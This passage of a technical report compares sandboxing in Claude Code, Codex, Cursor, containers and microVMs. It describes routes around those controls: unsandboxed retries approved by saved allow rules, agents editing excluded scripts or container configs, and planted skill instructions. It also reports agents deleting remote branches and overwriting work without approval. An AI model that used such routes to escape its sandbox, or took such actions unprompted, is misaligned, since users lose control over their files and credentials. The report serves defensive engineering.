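Claude Code also protects its settings, skills (saved instructions for the agent), hooks and list of MCP servers, in both the project and the directories above it, for the same reason that Codex protects `.codex`. The sandbox also protects shell startup files and editor settings in the working directory, as well as most of the user's own Claude Code directory.

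A less obvious group of files would make Git treat the working directory as a bare repository, which keeps its data at the top level instead of in `.git`. Git might then load configuration that a sandboxed command had written. On Linux, the sandbox deletes some of these files if they appear while a command is running.

Users can't exempt a protected path, even by adding an entry that makes it writable. The only way to remove the protection is to turn off all the file limits. The protection sometimes interferes with ordinary work. For instance, if a project stores a skill in its repository, switching branches can fail because Git has to replace a protected file. The user can then approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the Git command in another terminal.

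On Linux, the sandbox protects a file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at its path. If the session ends abruptly, the placeholder can remain and prevent Claude Code from saving later "don't ask again" choices. The `claude doctor` command lists these leftover placeholders so the user can delete them.

### The host-name proxy

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through the proxy that stopped the credential theft in the earlier test run. On Linux, the command has a private network, as in Codex, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

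Claude Code uses environment variables to direct programs to the proxy. A program that ignores these variables can't connect at all, unlike in the first Codex sandbox on Windows.

The proxy has a list of denied domains as well as allowed ones, and the denied list takes precedence. If a host is on neither list, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt and can allow the host for the session or permanently. Allowing it permanently saves a web-fetch rule, which also lets the agent's own web tool fetch from that domain.

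The `dontAsk` mode refuses connections to unlisted hosts. Bypass mode allows them, so using it with the sandbox leaves almost no network limit by default. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks unlisted hosts in every mode.

Since version 2.1.271, the agent in auto mode lists the hosts a command needs. The automatic reviewer checks them together with the command, so it can judge whether each host makes sense for that command. Approval opens those hosts only to that command and only while it runs. If the command tries to reach another host, the proxy blocks the connection, and the agent can propose the command again with that host added.

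By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't check what a command sends to an allowed host. It also relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination and reach a host that isn't allowed.

A company can replace the proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. The company's proxy then has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code stops applying its own domain lists and prompts to that traffic.

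Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has also blocked connections to an allowed host name if it resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. These include the address where cloud servers can get information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. Claude Code still connects to a company's private network if the host name is allowed, whereas Codex's proxy normally blocks private addresses.

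### Credential masking

Users can protect a credential from sandboxed commands by denying it or masking it. Commands can't read a denied file, and Claude Code removes a denied environment variable before the command starts, so child processes can't inherit it. But a tool that needs a denied credential can't log in.

Masking lets a tool use a credential without ever holding it. Suppose the user masks an environment variable that contains a GitHub token:

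1. Claude Code gives the command a placeholder instead of the token.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request to GitHub, as it would with the real token.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the host is both on the list of allowed domains and approved for this credential.
4. If it is, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request.

If a hostile test script prints the variable or sends it to another host, it reveals only the placeholder. Soldani calls masking "a grant of use, not a redaction". The script can't steal the token, but during the session it can still use the token for anything it permits on the approved host, including deleting repositories if the token allows that. Masking therefore works best with a token that has few rights.

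Masking needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token stays secret. Leaving out the list of approved hosts is riskier, because the proxy then inserts the real token into requests to every allowed domain.

Anthropic added masking for credential files on Linux and WSL2 in August (Anthropic, 2026). On macOS, commands can't read a masked file at all, so tools that need it can't log in. The user can mask only the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the whole file, including any secret in it. A stricter option blocks the file instead.

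Requests to Amazon's cloud service carry a signature calculated from the secret key, so the proxy has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, including certain streaming uploads, so those requests fail.

Claude Code ignores masking entries in a project's own settings because masking lets the proxy send out a real secret. Otherwise, the settings in a downloaded repository could control where the proxy sends the user's token.

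### The unsandboxed retry

As in Codex, the model may ask to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, which gives the command all the user's rights. In Claude Code, the permission mode normally determines who decides whether to allow the retry.

| Permission mode | Who decides on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| `acceptEdits`, which approves file edits in the project automatically | The user |
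| Auto | The automatic reviewer |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody: Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass | Nobody: the command runs |
| Plan, in which the agent proposes changes before making them | By default, the automatic reviewer if auto mode is available, otherwise the user; nobody in a terminal session with bypass mode available |

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so the user gets no prompt. This makes "don't ask again" riskier than it looks. Suppose the user chose that option for `npm test *`, and the tests include the credential-stealing script from the start of this report. The sandbox blocks the script's connection and the tests fail. If the agent treats this as an ordinary network problem and retries outside the sandbox, the saved rule approves the retry, and the script can send the credentials out. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation still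 described the retry as requiring the user's permission.

Users can add the ask rule `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` to make Claude Code prompt before it retries a Bash command outside the sandbox, even in auto mode or bypass mode, and even if an allow rule matches. The setting that blocks reads outside the working directories also forces a prompt in those modes for any retry that Anthropic says "needs approval". Users can turn off retries completely by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

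### Excluded commands and missing dependencies

Turning off the retry doesn't affect excluded commands, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox from the start. The user lists them in `excludedCommands`, using the same pattern syntax as permission rules. These commands still go through the usual permission checks, so in auto mode the reviewer checks any that aren't read-only or covered by an allow rule.

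Claude Code applies exclusions narrowly. A line with several commands stays in the sandbox unless every command matches an entry. A line that changes directory or sends output to a file also stays in the sandbox. So does an excluded program started by a sandboxed script, because Claude Code checks only the text of the agent's command.

Even a narrow exclusion pattern can give the agent broad access. If the user excludes a script in the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls exclusion "a convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends instead adding a single writable path or allowed host if that is all the tool needs.

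To close this route, a user has to keep the list of excluded commands empty and prevent the repository from adding to it. A repository's settings can exclude commands unless the sandbox is "admin-required", which makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Turning off the retry in managed settings or through the `--settings` option makes the sandbox admin-required, but turning it off in ordinary user settings doesn't. Administrators can't stop developers from adding exclusions to their own user settings.

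The sandbox may also fail to start. On Linux, it needs bubblewrap and `socat`, a program that passes network traffic to the proxy. If either is missing, or if the machine runs native Windows, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, even if the user turned it on. If `failIfUnavailable` is set to `true`, Claude Code exits at startup instead.

On Linux, the sandbox can start without the seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. The `/sandbox` panel shows whether the filter is missing.

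The following user settings close most of these routes for a JavaScript project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "credentials": {
      "files": [{ "path": "~/.ssh", "mode": "deny" }]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

If a test script tries to steal an SSH key under these settings, it can't open the key or connect to an unknown host, and the agent can't retry the test outside the sandbox. A repository could still exclude its own test command from the sandbox, so the user should pass these settings through `--settings` when working on unfamiliar code.

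### What stops working inside the sandbox

In its March 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Some failures are easy to fix. The JavaScript test runner Jest can hang because it uses a file-watching program that doesn't work in the sandbox. Turning off file watching fixes this without loosening any of the sandbox's limits. For other tools, users have to give up some protection.

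Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to exclude the Docker commands they need from the sandbox, preferably with a narrow pattern such as `docker compose *`. Those commands then have no file or network limits, and the agent can edit the project file that defines what Docker Compose runs. On macOS, users could instead let sandboxed commands contact Docker directly, but Anthropic warns that this effectively gives those commands access to the host system.

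Some Go-based tools on macOS may fail to verify a server's identity when they run in the sandbox. Anthropic's examples are `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, which manage GitHub projects and cloud systems. The usual fix is to exclude each tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the user's full access and its stored credentials. If a company uses its own decrypting proxy, Anthropic recommends letting sandboxed commands contact the macOS service that checks certificates. The tools can then stay in the sandbox, but data might leak through that service.

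Most database clients ignore the proxy variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests excluding the one script that needs the database from the sandbox and adding an ask rule so that the user approves each run. The script then runs without file or network limits. If it is in the project, the agent can edit it, so the user needs to review it at each prompt, and people tend to stop doing such repeated checks carefully.

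Git over SSH also fails on macOS, because Git's connection can't authenticate to the sandbox's proxy. Anthropic recommends an HTTPS address for the remote repository, which keeps Git in the sandbox but requires a credential such as an access token. Users who must keep SSH can exclude Git's network commands from the sandbox, but those commands can then reach any host. On Linux, Git over SSH works once the user allows the host, provided Git can read the SSH key. The settings above hide the key directory, so a user with those settings would need HTTPS on Linux too.

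By default, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a development server or database running on the user's machine. On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` permits these connections, but it opens every local port. A command could then act outside the sandbox through a debugger or another service that doesn't require a password. The setting also lets commands accept connections, possibly from other machines.

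On Linux, `allowLocalBinding` has no effect because each command has its own private local network. A test can reach a server that it starts itself. To let it reach a server that is already running, the user has to exclude the test command from the sandbox, which removes the command's file and network limits.

A few other settings keep a command in the sandbox but remove much of its protection. On macOS, allowing Apple Events lets commands open files and applications, but also lets them start programs outside the sandbox without a prompt. On Linux, another setting lets commands create user namespaces, which the Chromium browser needs for its own sandbox. Anthropic warns that this setting can let code escape Claude Code's sandbox, and advises users not to rely on any of that sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command while the setting is on.

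## Cursor's change from command allowlists to a sandbox

Before version 2.0, Cursor relied on an allowlist and prompted the user about any command that wasn't on it. Version 2.0, released in late October 2025, ran the agent's commands in a sandbox by default on macOS, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Some Cursor users objected because commands they had expected to approve now ran without a prompt.

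### Why Cursor stopped refining the allowlist

Cursor's announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, explains that broad allowlist entries gave the agent more access than Cursor wanted, with examples including a whole shell and `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. `find` was also a problem because it can start other programs as well as search for files. Cursor chose to run commands automatically within limits that the operating system enforces, rather than build a much more detailed allowlist. This seems sensible because a command's text may reveal little about what it will do.

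*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, February 2026) gives approval fatigue as another reason for the change, and says it gets worse when engineers run several agents and have to switch between the agents' prompts. According to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, version 2.0 also let users run up to eight agents at once on a single request, so prompting for every unlisted command would have become even more disruptive.

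The allowlist also had a flaw. In Cursor versions before 2.3, some shell commands could run without an allowlist entry or approval, so a prompt injection could influence trusted commands, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an official US advisory from January 2026. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* now describes allowlists as best-effort guardrails and sandboxing as a deterministic control.

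### What changed with automatic running switched on

The main change affected commands that the user had never listed.

| Proposed command | Earlier allowlist mode | Sandbox mode in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| On the allowlist | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt, outside the sandbox |
| Not on the allowlist | Cursor prompts the user | Runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
| Not on the allowlist, and needs the internet | Cursor prompts the user | Fails in the sandbox, or the agent asks to run it outside |

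Before the change, an allowlist entry let a command run without a prompt. Afterward, it also let the command run outside the sandbox, as an allow rule does in Codex. A user who kept a broad entry for `npx` therefore got no sandbox protection when the agent ran `npx`, even though Cursor built the sandbox because of such entries.

According to Cursor's *Terminal* documentation from May 2026, when a sandboxed command fails, the user can skip it, run it once without the sandbox, or add it to the allowlist. Adding it to the allowlist gives every later run of that command full access to the machine.

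As in Codex, commands inside the sandbox can still damage the project's own files. In the forum thread *2.0.73: executing unauthorized commands!*, a user reports that the agent undid a change without asking for approval by restoring a file from version control, which wiped out the earlier work in it. A staff member called this a bug in which sandbox mode bypassed the allowlist. But in a thread about a February 2026 version, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, staff said Cursor meant the sandbox to replace the allowlist. The settings page still displayed the allowlist directly below the sandbox option, so users could easily assume that unlisted commands would need approval.

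### A policy for each workspace

Cursor considered four ways to limit commands on macOS. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run, and programs the agent wrote or modified could then have inherited the trust placed in Cursor. Containers would have restricted the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor chose Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses.

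Cursor generates the Seatbelt policy when it runs a command, using the workspace's settings, any administrator settings, and `.cursorignore`, a file where the user lists paths to hide from the agent. Two projects on the same computer can therefore have different limits.

Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* explains how users and projects can adjust these limits. When a user's file and a project's file conflict, the project's settings generally take priority. Cursor combines their lists of extra writable paths and allowed domains, so a project's file can widen the sandbox, and it is worth checking that file before working in an unfamiliar repository. A company can replace the combined domain list with its own. Neither file can override Cursor's built-in protections.

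Those protections prevent commands from changing Git hooks, editor settings and most of Cursor's own configuration. The project's folders for agent rules, commands and skills stay writable, which lets the agent help maintain them but could also let a hostile command plant instructions there for a later session. Claude Code's sandbox protects skills for this reason.

In Cursor 2.0, commands had no network access by default. Version 2.5 introduced three network settings. The default setting allows the domains in `sandbox.json` and those on Cursor's own list, which includes package registries, code hosts and cloud services. Ordinary package installations are therefore less likely to need approval, but a script can send data to more places.

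By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the disk, including the folder that holds SSH keys. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a stricter setting, added on 1 October 2026, that lets them freely read only the workspace, a list of approved paths, and the system files that common tools need. The setting also covers the agent's built-in file reads and searches, whereas Claude Code controls its own built-in reads and searches separately from its sandbox.

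### Ignored files on Linux

On Linux, Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, as early versions of Codex did. Existing open-source sandboxes didn't support `.cursorignore`, so Cursor combined the two mechanisms itself.

Ignored files are difficult to hide because they usually sit among files that the agent needs. Cursor finds the ignored files in the workspace, then gives the command a layered view of the workspace, called an overlay file system. In this view, Cursor covers each ignored file with a copy that Landlock prevents the command from reading or changing. A test script that tries to open an ignored password file gets an error, while the rest of the project works as usual.

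Finding and covering these files is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox, according to Betts and colleagues. Cursor doesn't need this step on macOS, where Seatbelt can check each path when a program tries to access it.

The sandbox also depends on features that some Linux machines lack. According to Cursor's July 2026 documentation, it needs kernel 6.2 or later and permission to create user namespaces. Without them, Cursor goes back to asking for approval before it runs commands. The user has to answer prompts again, but this is safer than Claude Code's default of running commands unsandboxed when its sandbox can't start.

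### Windows without a full native sandbox

In February 2026, Cursor ran its Linux sandbox inside WSL2 on Windows. Betts and colleagues explain that most of Windows' own sandboxing mechanisms suited browsers rather than general development tools, and that Cursor was working with Microsoft to get the missing features.

Some Windows users had already encountered a partial sandbox that ran outside WSL2. In *Cannot run any commands due to sandbox on windows in 2.5*, a user's log includes a warning that Cursor could block direct connections only on a "best-effort" basis. In *Agent Shell fails in Agents Window but succeeds in IDE mode*, a staff member later described the Windows sandbox as a network proxy that didn't isolate files.

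Newer versions of Cursor hide the sandbox option on Windows, but a saved setting from an older version could remain active. *Agent Shell tool returns 'no exit status'* describes a case where this made every agent command fail, and the user couldn't find a sandbox setting to turn off. Enabling the older terminal tool fixed the problem.

Cursor had not released a full native Windows sandbox by September 2026. In replies to Zhou_Fang's *Windows stdio MCP fails*, Cursor staff said that Windows didn't yet support the sandbox that the company's network policy required for local MCP servers. Cursor blocked those servers from starting, and staff suggested that an administrator allow them to run without a sandbox. Microsoft's general release of MXC in October may provide what Cursor needs, since Codex can already use MXC to run its commands on Windows.

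### Teaching the agent about the sandbox

An agent that doesn't know about the sandbox may mistake a blocked connection for a broken server. Cursor therefore changed the shell tool description it gives the model to state whether commands have file, Git and network access, and how the agent can ask for more. To refine the description, the developers ran a few common tasks, noted where the agent behaved unexpectedly, adjusted the text and ran the tasks again.

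Cursor then compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor Bench, its internal benchmark. Sandboxed agents often kept retrying the same command without asking for more access. For example, an agent might repeat a package installation that could not succeed because the sandbox blocked the network.

Cursor responded by adding the sandbox limit responsible to the result the agent receives after a failure, sometimes with a recommendation to ask for wider permissions. Betts and colleagues report that agents then recovered "far more gracefully" and that benchmark performance "improved significantly". They give no scores, so it isn't clear how large the improvement was or whether sandboxed agents performed as well as unsandboxed ones.

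With clearer error messages, the agent makes fewer pointless retries, but it may also ask to leave the sandbox more often. Betts and colleagues hope to eventually train agents on the limits of their environment, so that the agents rely less on reminders.

### The 40% reduction in stops

Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which they say saves users hours of review. They don't say how many users or sessions they compared, what counted as a stop, or whether the two groups did similar work.

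The mix of users in the unsandboxed group matters most, because it could make the sandbox's effect look larger or smaller than it was. Those who approve every command get many prompts, while those in Run Everything, Cursor's bypass mode, get almost none. Users who chose the sandbox may also have had tasks or tools that worked well inside it.

Like Anthropic's 84%, this figure measures interruptions rather than harm, and the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different products.

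By February, a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. That is substantial for a new feature, but rather low for one that Cursor had made the default on macOS. Cursor excluded Team and Enterprise customers from the first release, and some models didn't support the sandbox at first. Other users had turned it off.

### What users said went wrong

Posts on Cursor's forum show how the sandbox could fail, but not how often it did. People with a working sandbox have little reason to post, and most of the posts are from individual users whose explanations may be wrong.

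Users often complained about running build tools in the sandbox. In *Limit auto-sandbox commands*, one user reports that any command from the package manager `pnpm` caused a memory leak, which twice forced a shutdown of the computer. For another user, commands from Microsoft's `dotnet` tools timed out. That user wrote a rule telling the agent to run them outside the sandbox, but estimated that the agent ignored it 80% of the time. The same user had found the sandbox "a great feature" on a JavaScript project, so how well it worked evidently depended on the tools.

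In *2.0 - A step in the wrong direction*, a user says a simple code check failed because the sandbox hid the project's installed packages. GitHub's command-line program also needed extra configuration, and another tool needed to write logs in the home directory. The user gave up and let every command run automatically, which they described as "being less secure than I was before sandboxing was introduced". This is the opposite of what Cursor intended, and similar to how approval fatigue leads people to turn on bypass mode.

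Others went back to approving commands. When PowerShell failed in the Windows sandbox, staff advised users to turn off automatic running or enable the older terminal tool, and warned that Cursor would then ask them to confirm commands. One user who followed this advice still had the same errors. The older tool also restored the allowlist, as staff explained in *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, but users had to know where to find it.

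In the thread *Git Bash Fails in Cursor Shell Tool on Windows*, a user added a project rule telling the agent to request full permissions for every Bash command, but the errors continued. Staff replied that rules wouldn't help because the conflict was between the sandbox and the shell. Another user in the thread said an update had turned the sandbox back on.

In *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, a user of a late January 2026 version describes the same failure that Cursor found on its benchmark. The agent almost always tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and only then asked for permission. The user also wanted the allowlist and sandbox as separate settings, because they solve different problems. This criticism seems fair, since sandboxing a command doesn't establish whether the user wanted a particular commit or deletion.

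### The allowlist returns alongside automatic review

Cursor moved closer to that separation in May 2026, when version 3.5 merged sandbox mode into Allowlist mode, where the sandbox is optional. A user can turn it off and approve each unlisted command individually. If the list is also empty, Cursor asks before every command, as it did under the old setting.

A week later, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review, an automatic reviewer with the same name as Codex's. It became the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the allowlist run immediately, other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and the reviewer handles the rest. If the sandbox blocks a command, the reviewer also decides whether the agent can retry it outside.

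Cursor's reviewer, unlike Claude Code's, can open a script before deciding whether to let it run, so it could spot the credential theft in the earlier test. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from internal sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but don't report how many dangerous actions it missed. Cursor calls the reviewer a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

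To some users, the sandbox seemed unnecessary once there was a reviewer. One replied to the announcement by asking for Auto-review without the sandbox, saying the sandbox "never properly works, just confuses the model". Removing the sandbox would avoid the compatibility problems, but any script the reviewer wrongly approved would then run with all the user's rights.

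## Containers and virtual machines around the whole agent

The sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor mainly confine the agent's commands and leave the harness outside. A container or a virtual machine can hold the whole agent instead. A container is an isolated environment that shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, separated from the host by virtualised hardware.

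### What moves inside the boundary

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares six ways to isolate Claude Code. All except the built-in sandbox put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary, along with its file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts the agent's own tools as well as its shell commands. In a container, neither a shell command nor the `Read` tool can open a credential file unless someone put it there. workmux's *Alternatives*, which describes a tool for running whole agents in containers or virtual machines, says that host files the user hasn't mounted "do not exist inside the sandbox". The credential-stealing test script from the start of this report would search the container's home directory and find no credentials from the user's real one.

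Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta package, isolates the whole Claude Code process without a container by wrapping it in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. By default it blocks the network and nearly all writing, so the user has to allow connections to Anthropic's servers and writes to the project and Claude Code's configuration directory.

Anthropic advises denying writes to the files in the configuration directory that hold hooks, permission rules and similar settings, because a session could change them to loosen the limits on later sessions. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected paths only once, at launch, so if the agent later clones another repository, that repository's Git hooks are unprotected. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so it covers new repositories too.

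Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. For auto mode, it treats this isolation as useful but optional. Even with this isolation, any file the agent reads still goes to Anthropic or another model provider.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Like bubblewrap, a container uses namespaces to give its processes their own view of files, processes and the network. Their system calls still go directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape the container.

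A careless configuration can also expose the host, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of a container as "setup dependent". The guide's hardened example removes special administrative rights, makes the system files read-only, and limits memory and the number of processes. The container has no network, only a socket to a proxy outside it. The project files are also read-only, so an agent can review the code but can't fix it.

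gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Hostile code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and even then it would have only limited access to the host's kernel.

Firecracker runs small virtual machines (microVMs). A flaw in a microVM's kernel doesn't directly compromise the host. To reach the host, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the devices it emulates. Firecracker leaves out most emulated devices, so there is less code to attack.

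| | What it shares with the host | What could break it | Anthropic's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel, or an unsafe setting | Low overhead |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind gVisor's own | A flaw in gVisor, then one the attacker can reach in the host | Almost none for computation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower |
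| Firecracker | The hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or an emulated device | Starts in under 125 milliseconds, with under 5 MiB of extra memory |

gVisor's cost depends heavily on the work. A long calculation barely slows down, while installing a JavaScript project's packages, which creates thousands of small files, is probably near the bad end of the range. Firecracker's figures cover only the virtual machine itself. An agent also needs an operating system, a copy of the project and its dependencies, and preparing those can take minutes. This may be why Anthropic rates the overhead of virtual machines as high despite the quick start.

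Anthropic warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends on its hypervisor. Anthropic's experience suggests that the choice between them may matter less than the software around them. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy Anthropic had written itself.

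Separate sandboxes can also isolate agents from each other. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, an example from the gVisor project, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three general-purpose agents, each in its own gVisor sandbox. The models and the agents' chat server also ran under gVisor. An agent that follows planted instructions here doesn't automatically get access to the other agents' files, although it can still send them messages.

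### Codex cloud

Codex cloud runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers. Its main protection is the order in which it does things, which OpenAI's *Cloud environments* sets out:

1. Codex prepares a container with the repository at the branch the user chose.
2. A setup script installs the dependencies. It has internet access and any secrets the user has stored, such as a token for a private package server.
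3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
4. The agent edits the code and runs the tests.
5. Codex shows the user its answer and the changes, and the user can open a pull request.

The agent can therefore use a private library without having the token used to download it. If the credential-stealing test script runs in step 4, the stored secrets have already been removed from its environment and it has no internet connection.

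This protection applies only to values the user stores as secrets. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so a token saved as one stays readable. If a setup script copies a secret into a configuration file, the copy presumably stays in the container. A hostile package's installation script that runs during setup (step 2) can access both the secrets and the network, so it could send the secrets out before the agent starts.

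Users can give the agent internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of domains for common dependencies, including broad sites such as github.com, google.com and azure.com. Users can also restrict the agent to web requests that normally only retrieve data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a program can still send out a small amount of data in the address it requests.

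An offline agent can't install a library that the setup script left out, so the user may have to change the script or allow access to the package server. Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours so that it doesn't have to repeat the setup for every task. On business plans, everyone who uses an environment shares this cache.

The cache may not help enough with heavy projects. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer with an unusually slow toolchain writes that setup often took 13 minutes or more, and that changing a few lines still took 15 minutes with caching. OpenAI suggests running Codex locally when a project is hard to set up in its cloud.

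### Claude Code on the web and its git proxy

Claude Code on the web gives each session a fresh virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic clones the repository there, runs the user's setup script and sets the network limits. Claude then does the work and pushes a branch to GitHub for the user to review.

Pushing to GitHub requires a credential, and a GitHub token usually allows much more than one push. Anthropic therefore keeps the real token outside the virtual machine. When the agent runs `git push`, Git presents a limited credential to a proxy. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the request, attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A script that copied the limited credential could use it with the proxy but would not have the user's GitHub token.

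Anthropic has loosened the proxy's checks. When it launched the service in October 2025, the proxy allowed pushes only to the session's configured branch. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described this limit in July 2026. By November, Anthropic stated that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". The proxy still blocks deleting a branch and pushing anything other than a branch, such as a tag.

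The proxy would therefore still stop an agent that misread an instruction and tried to delete remote branches, as one did in an incident Anthropic logged, but it wouldn't stop the agent from pushing to the main branch. Users who want to prevent that now have to set branch protection rules on GitHub, and someone who set up the service earlier may not know that the limit is gone.

The proxy also serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The connected GitHub account sets the wider limit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a session can access any repository that account can see, even if the company installed Anthropic's GitHub app on only a few. A company that wants a narrower limit has to restrict the account's access.

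Users can undo the protection by storing their own GitHub token as an environment variable. Claude Code passes that token unchanged into the virtual machine, where any command can read it.

For other services, users can store network secrets, which Anthropic added after July. These work much like credential masking in the local sandbox. A proxy outside the virtual machine attaches the key to requests to the hosts the user lists. Adding a network secret normally also lets the session reach those hosts, even if its network settings would otherwise block them.

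Claude Code's default network access is much wider than Codex cloud's. A new environment can reach package servers, code hosts and large cloud providers, including every subdomain of `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`. This lets the agent install a missing package partway through a task. But anyone can rent storage from the cloud providers, so a malicious script has many more places to send the source code. Turning off network access blocks these destinations but leaves Claude Code's own connection to Anthropic, which Anthropic says "may allow data to exit the VM".

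### A local dev container and its firewall

A dev container is a container in which an editor such as VS Code opens a project. The terminal, the build tools and Claude Code run inside it. The project files stay on the user's machine, and Docker mounts them in the container, so an edit in either place appears immediately in the other.

Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall. A script blocks outgoing connections except to an approved list of destinations, and Claude Code then runs under an account without administrator rights. With these limits in place, the user can turn on bypass mode and leave the agent to work alone.

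If the project contains the credential-stealing test, the test finds no SSH keys or cloud credentials from the host unless the user has mounted them. The firewall then blocks its connection to the unknown server. The agent can't retry outside the boundary, because the harness is inside too.

Running a firewall inside the container requires two additional administrative rights over the network, while Anthropic's hardened container removes all such rights. An agent running as an ordinary user can't normally use the rights the firewall needs, but a program that gained administrator rights in the container might be able to change the firewall. A company can avoid this risk by leaving out the firewall script and filtering traffic outside the container.

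OpenAI offers a similar dev container for Codex, with a firewall that uses a list of approved destinations. It calls the firewall a starting point and advises companies that depend on the list to add their own protection against DNS rebinding and outdated addresses.

### What mounts, credentials and Docker give back

A dev container can hand back much of what it took away, often for the sake of convenience.

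In bypass mode, the agent can change or delete any file in the mounted project, and those changes reach the host immediately. These files can include build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks that the user later runs or loads outside the container. The container has no protected paths of its own to prevent this.

The dev container's configuration is usually stored in the project, so an agent could edit it to weaken the firewall or mount more of the host the next time the user rebuilds the container. Similarly, if a company uses a file in the repository to copy its Claude Code policy into the container, anyone who can write to the repository can remove that step. Anthropic therefore recommends delivering strict policies through its servers or the company's device management.

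If an agent only needs to read the code, the user can mount the project read-only. If it also needs to make changes, an overlay file system can protect the original files by storing those changes in a separate layer, which the user has to review carefully before applying.

The agent's own login is another weak point. By default, rebuilding the container deletes its home directory, so the user has to sign in again. Anthropic's example avoids this by keeping the login data in permanent storage, separate for each project, but a hostile script in the container can read it there. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both advise using dev containers in bypass mode only with trusted repositories, although untrusted repositories are one of the situations where a user would most want isolation.

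Mounting the host's SSH keys or cloud credentials would expose those too. Anthropic recommends tokens that expire quickly or work for only one repository.

Developers often want an agent to start a database or another service in a separate container. But if the agent can send requests to the host's Docker service, it can get nearly as much control over the host as an administrator, whatever limits apply to its own container, because Docker normally runs with administrator rights and can mount any host directory in a new container. Running the agent in a virtual machine with its own Docker service can solve this, as Claude Code on the web does.

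### Why a sandbox inside a container may fail

A container around the whole agent doesn't separate the agent's commands from the harness, so running the command sandbox inside the container may be worthwhile. For example, the inner sandbox could protect Git hooks and settings in the mounted project.

On Linux, running an agent's sandbox inside a container often fails. Bubblewrap has to create new namespaces, which many containers forbid as part of their own protection. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can then fail with a permission error. Codex has the same problem if the container or its host blocks the operations that Codex's Linux sandbox needs.

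The user can give the container more rights so that the inner sandbox works, but this weakens the outer boundary. Claude Code has a setting, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, that lets its sandbox work with fewer rights. In October 2025, Anthropic warned that the setting "considerably weakens security" and said users should turn it on only if something else provides isolation.

OpenAI's simpler solution is to run Codex with full access inside the container and rely on the container alone for isolation. This is reasonable if the container holds only the project and a login of little value. But a hostile test script has the same access as Codex and can read Codex's login.

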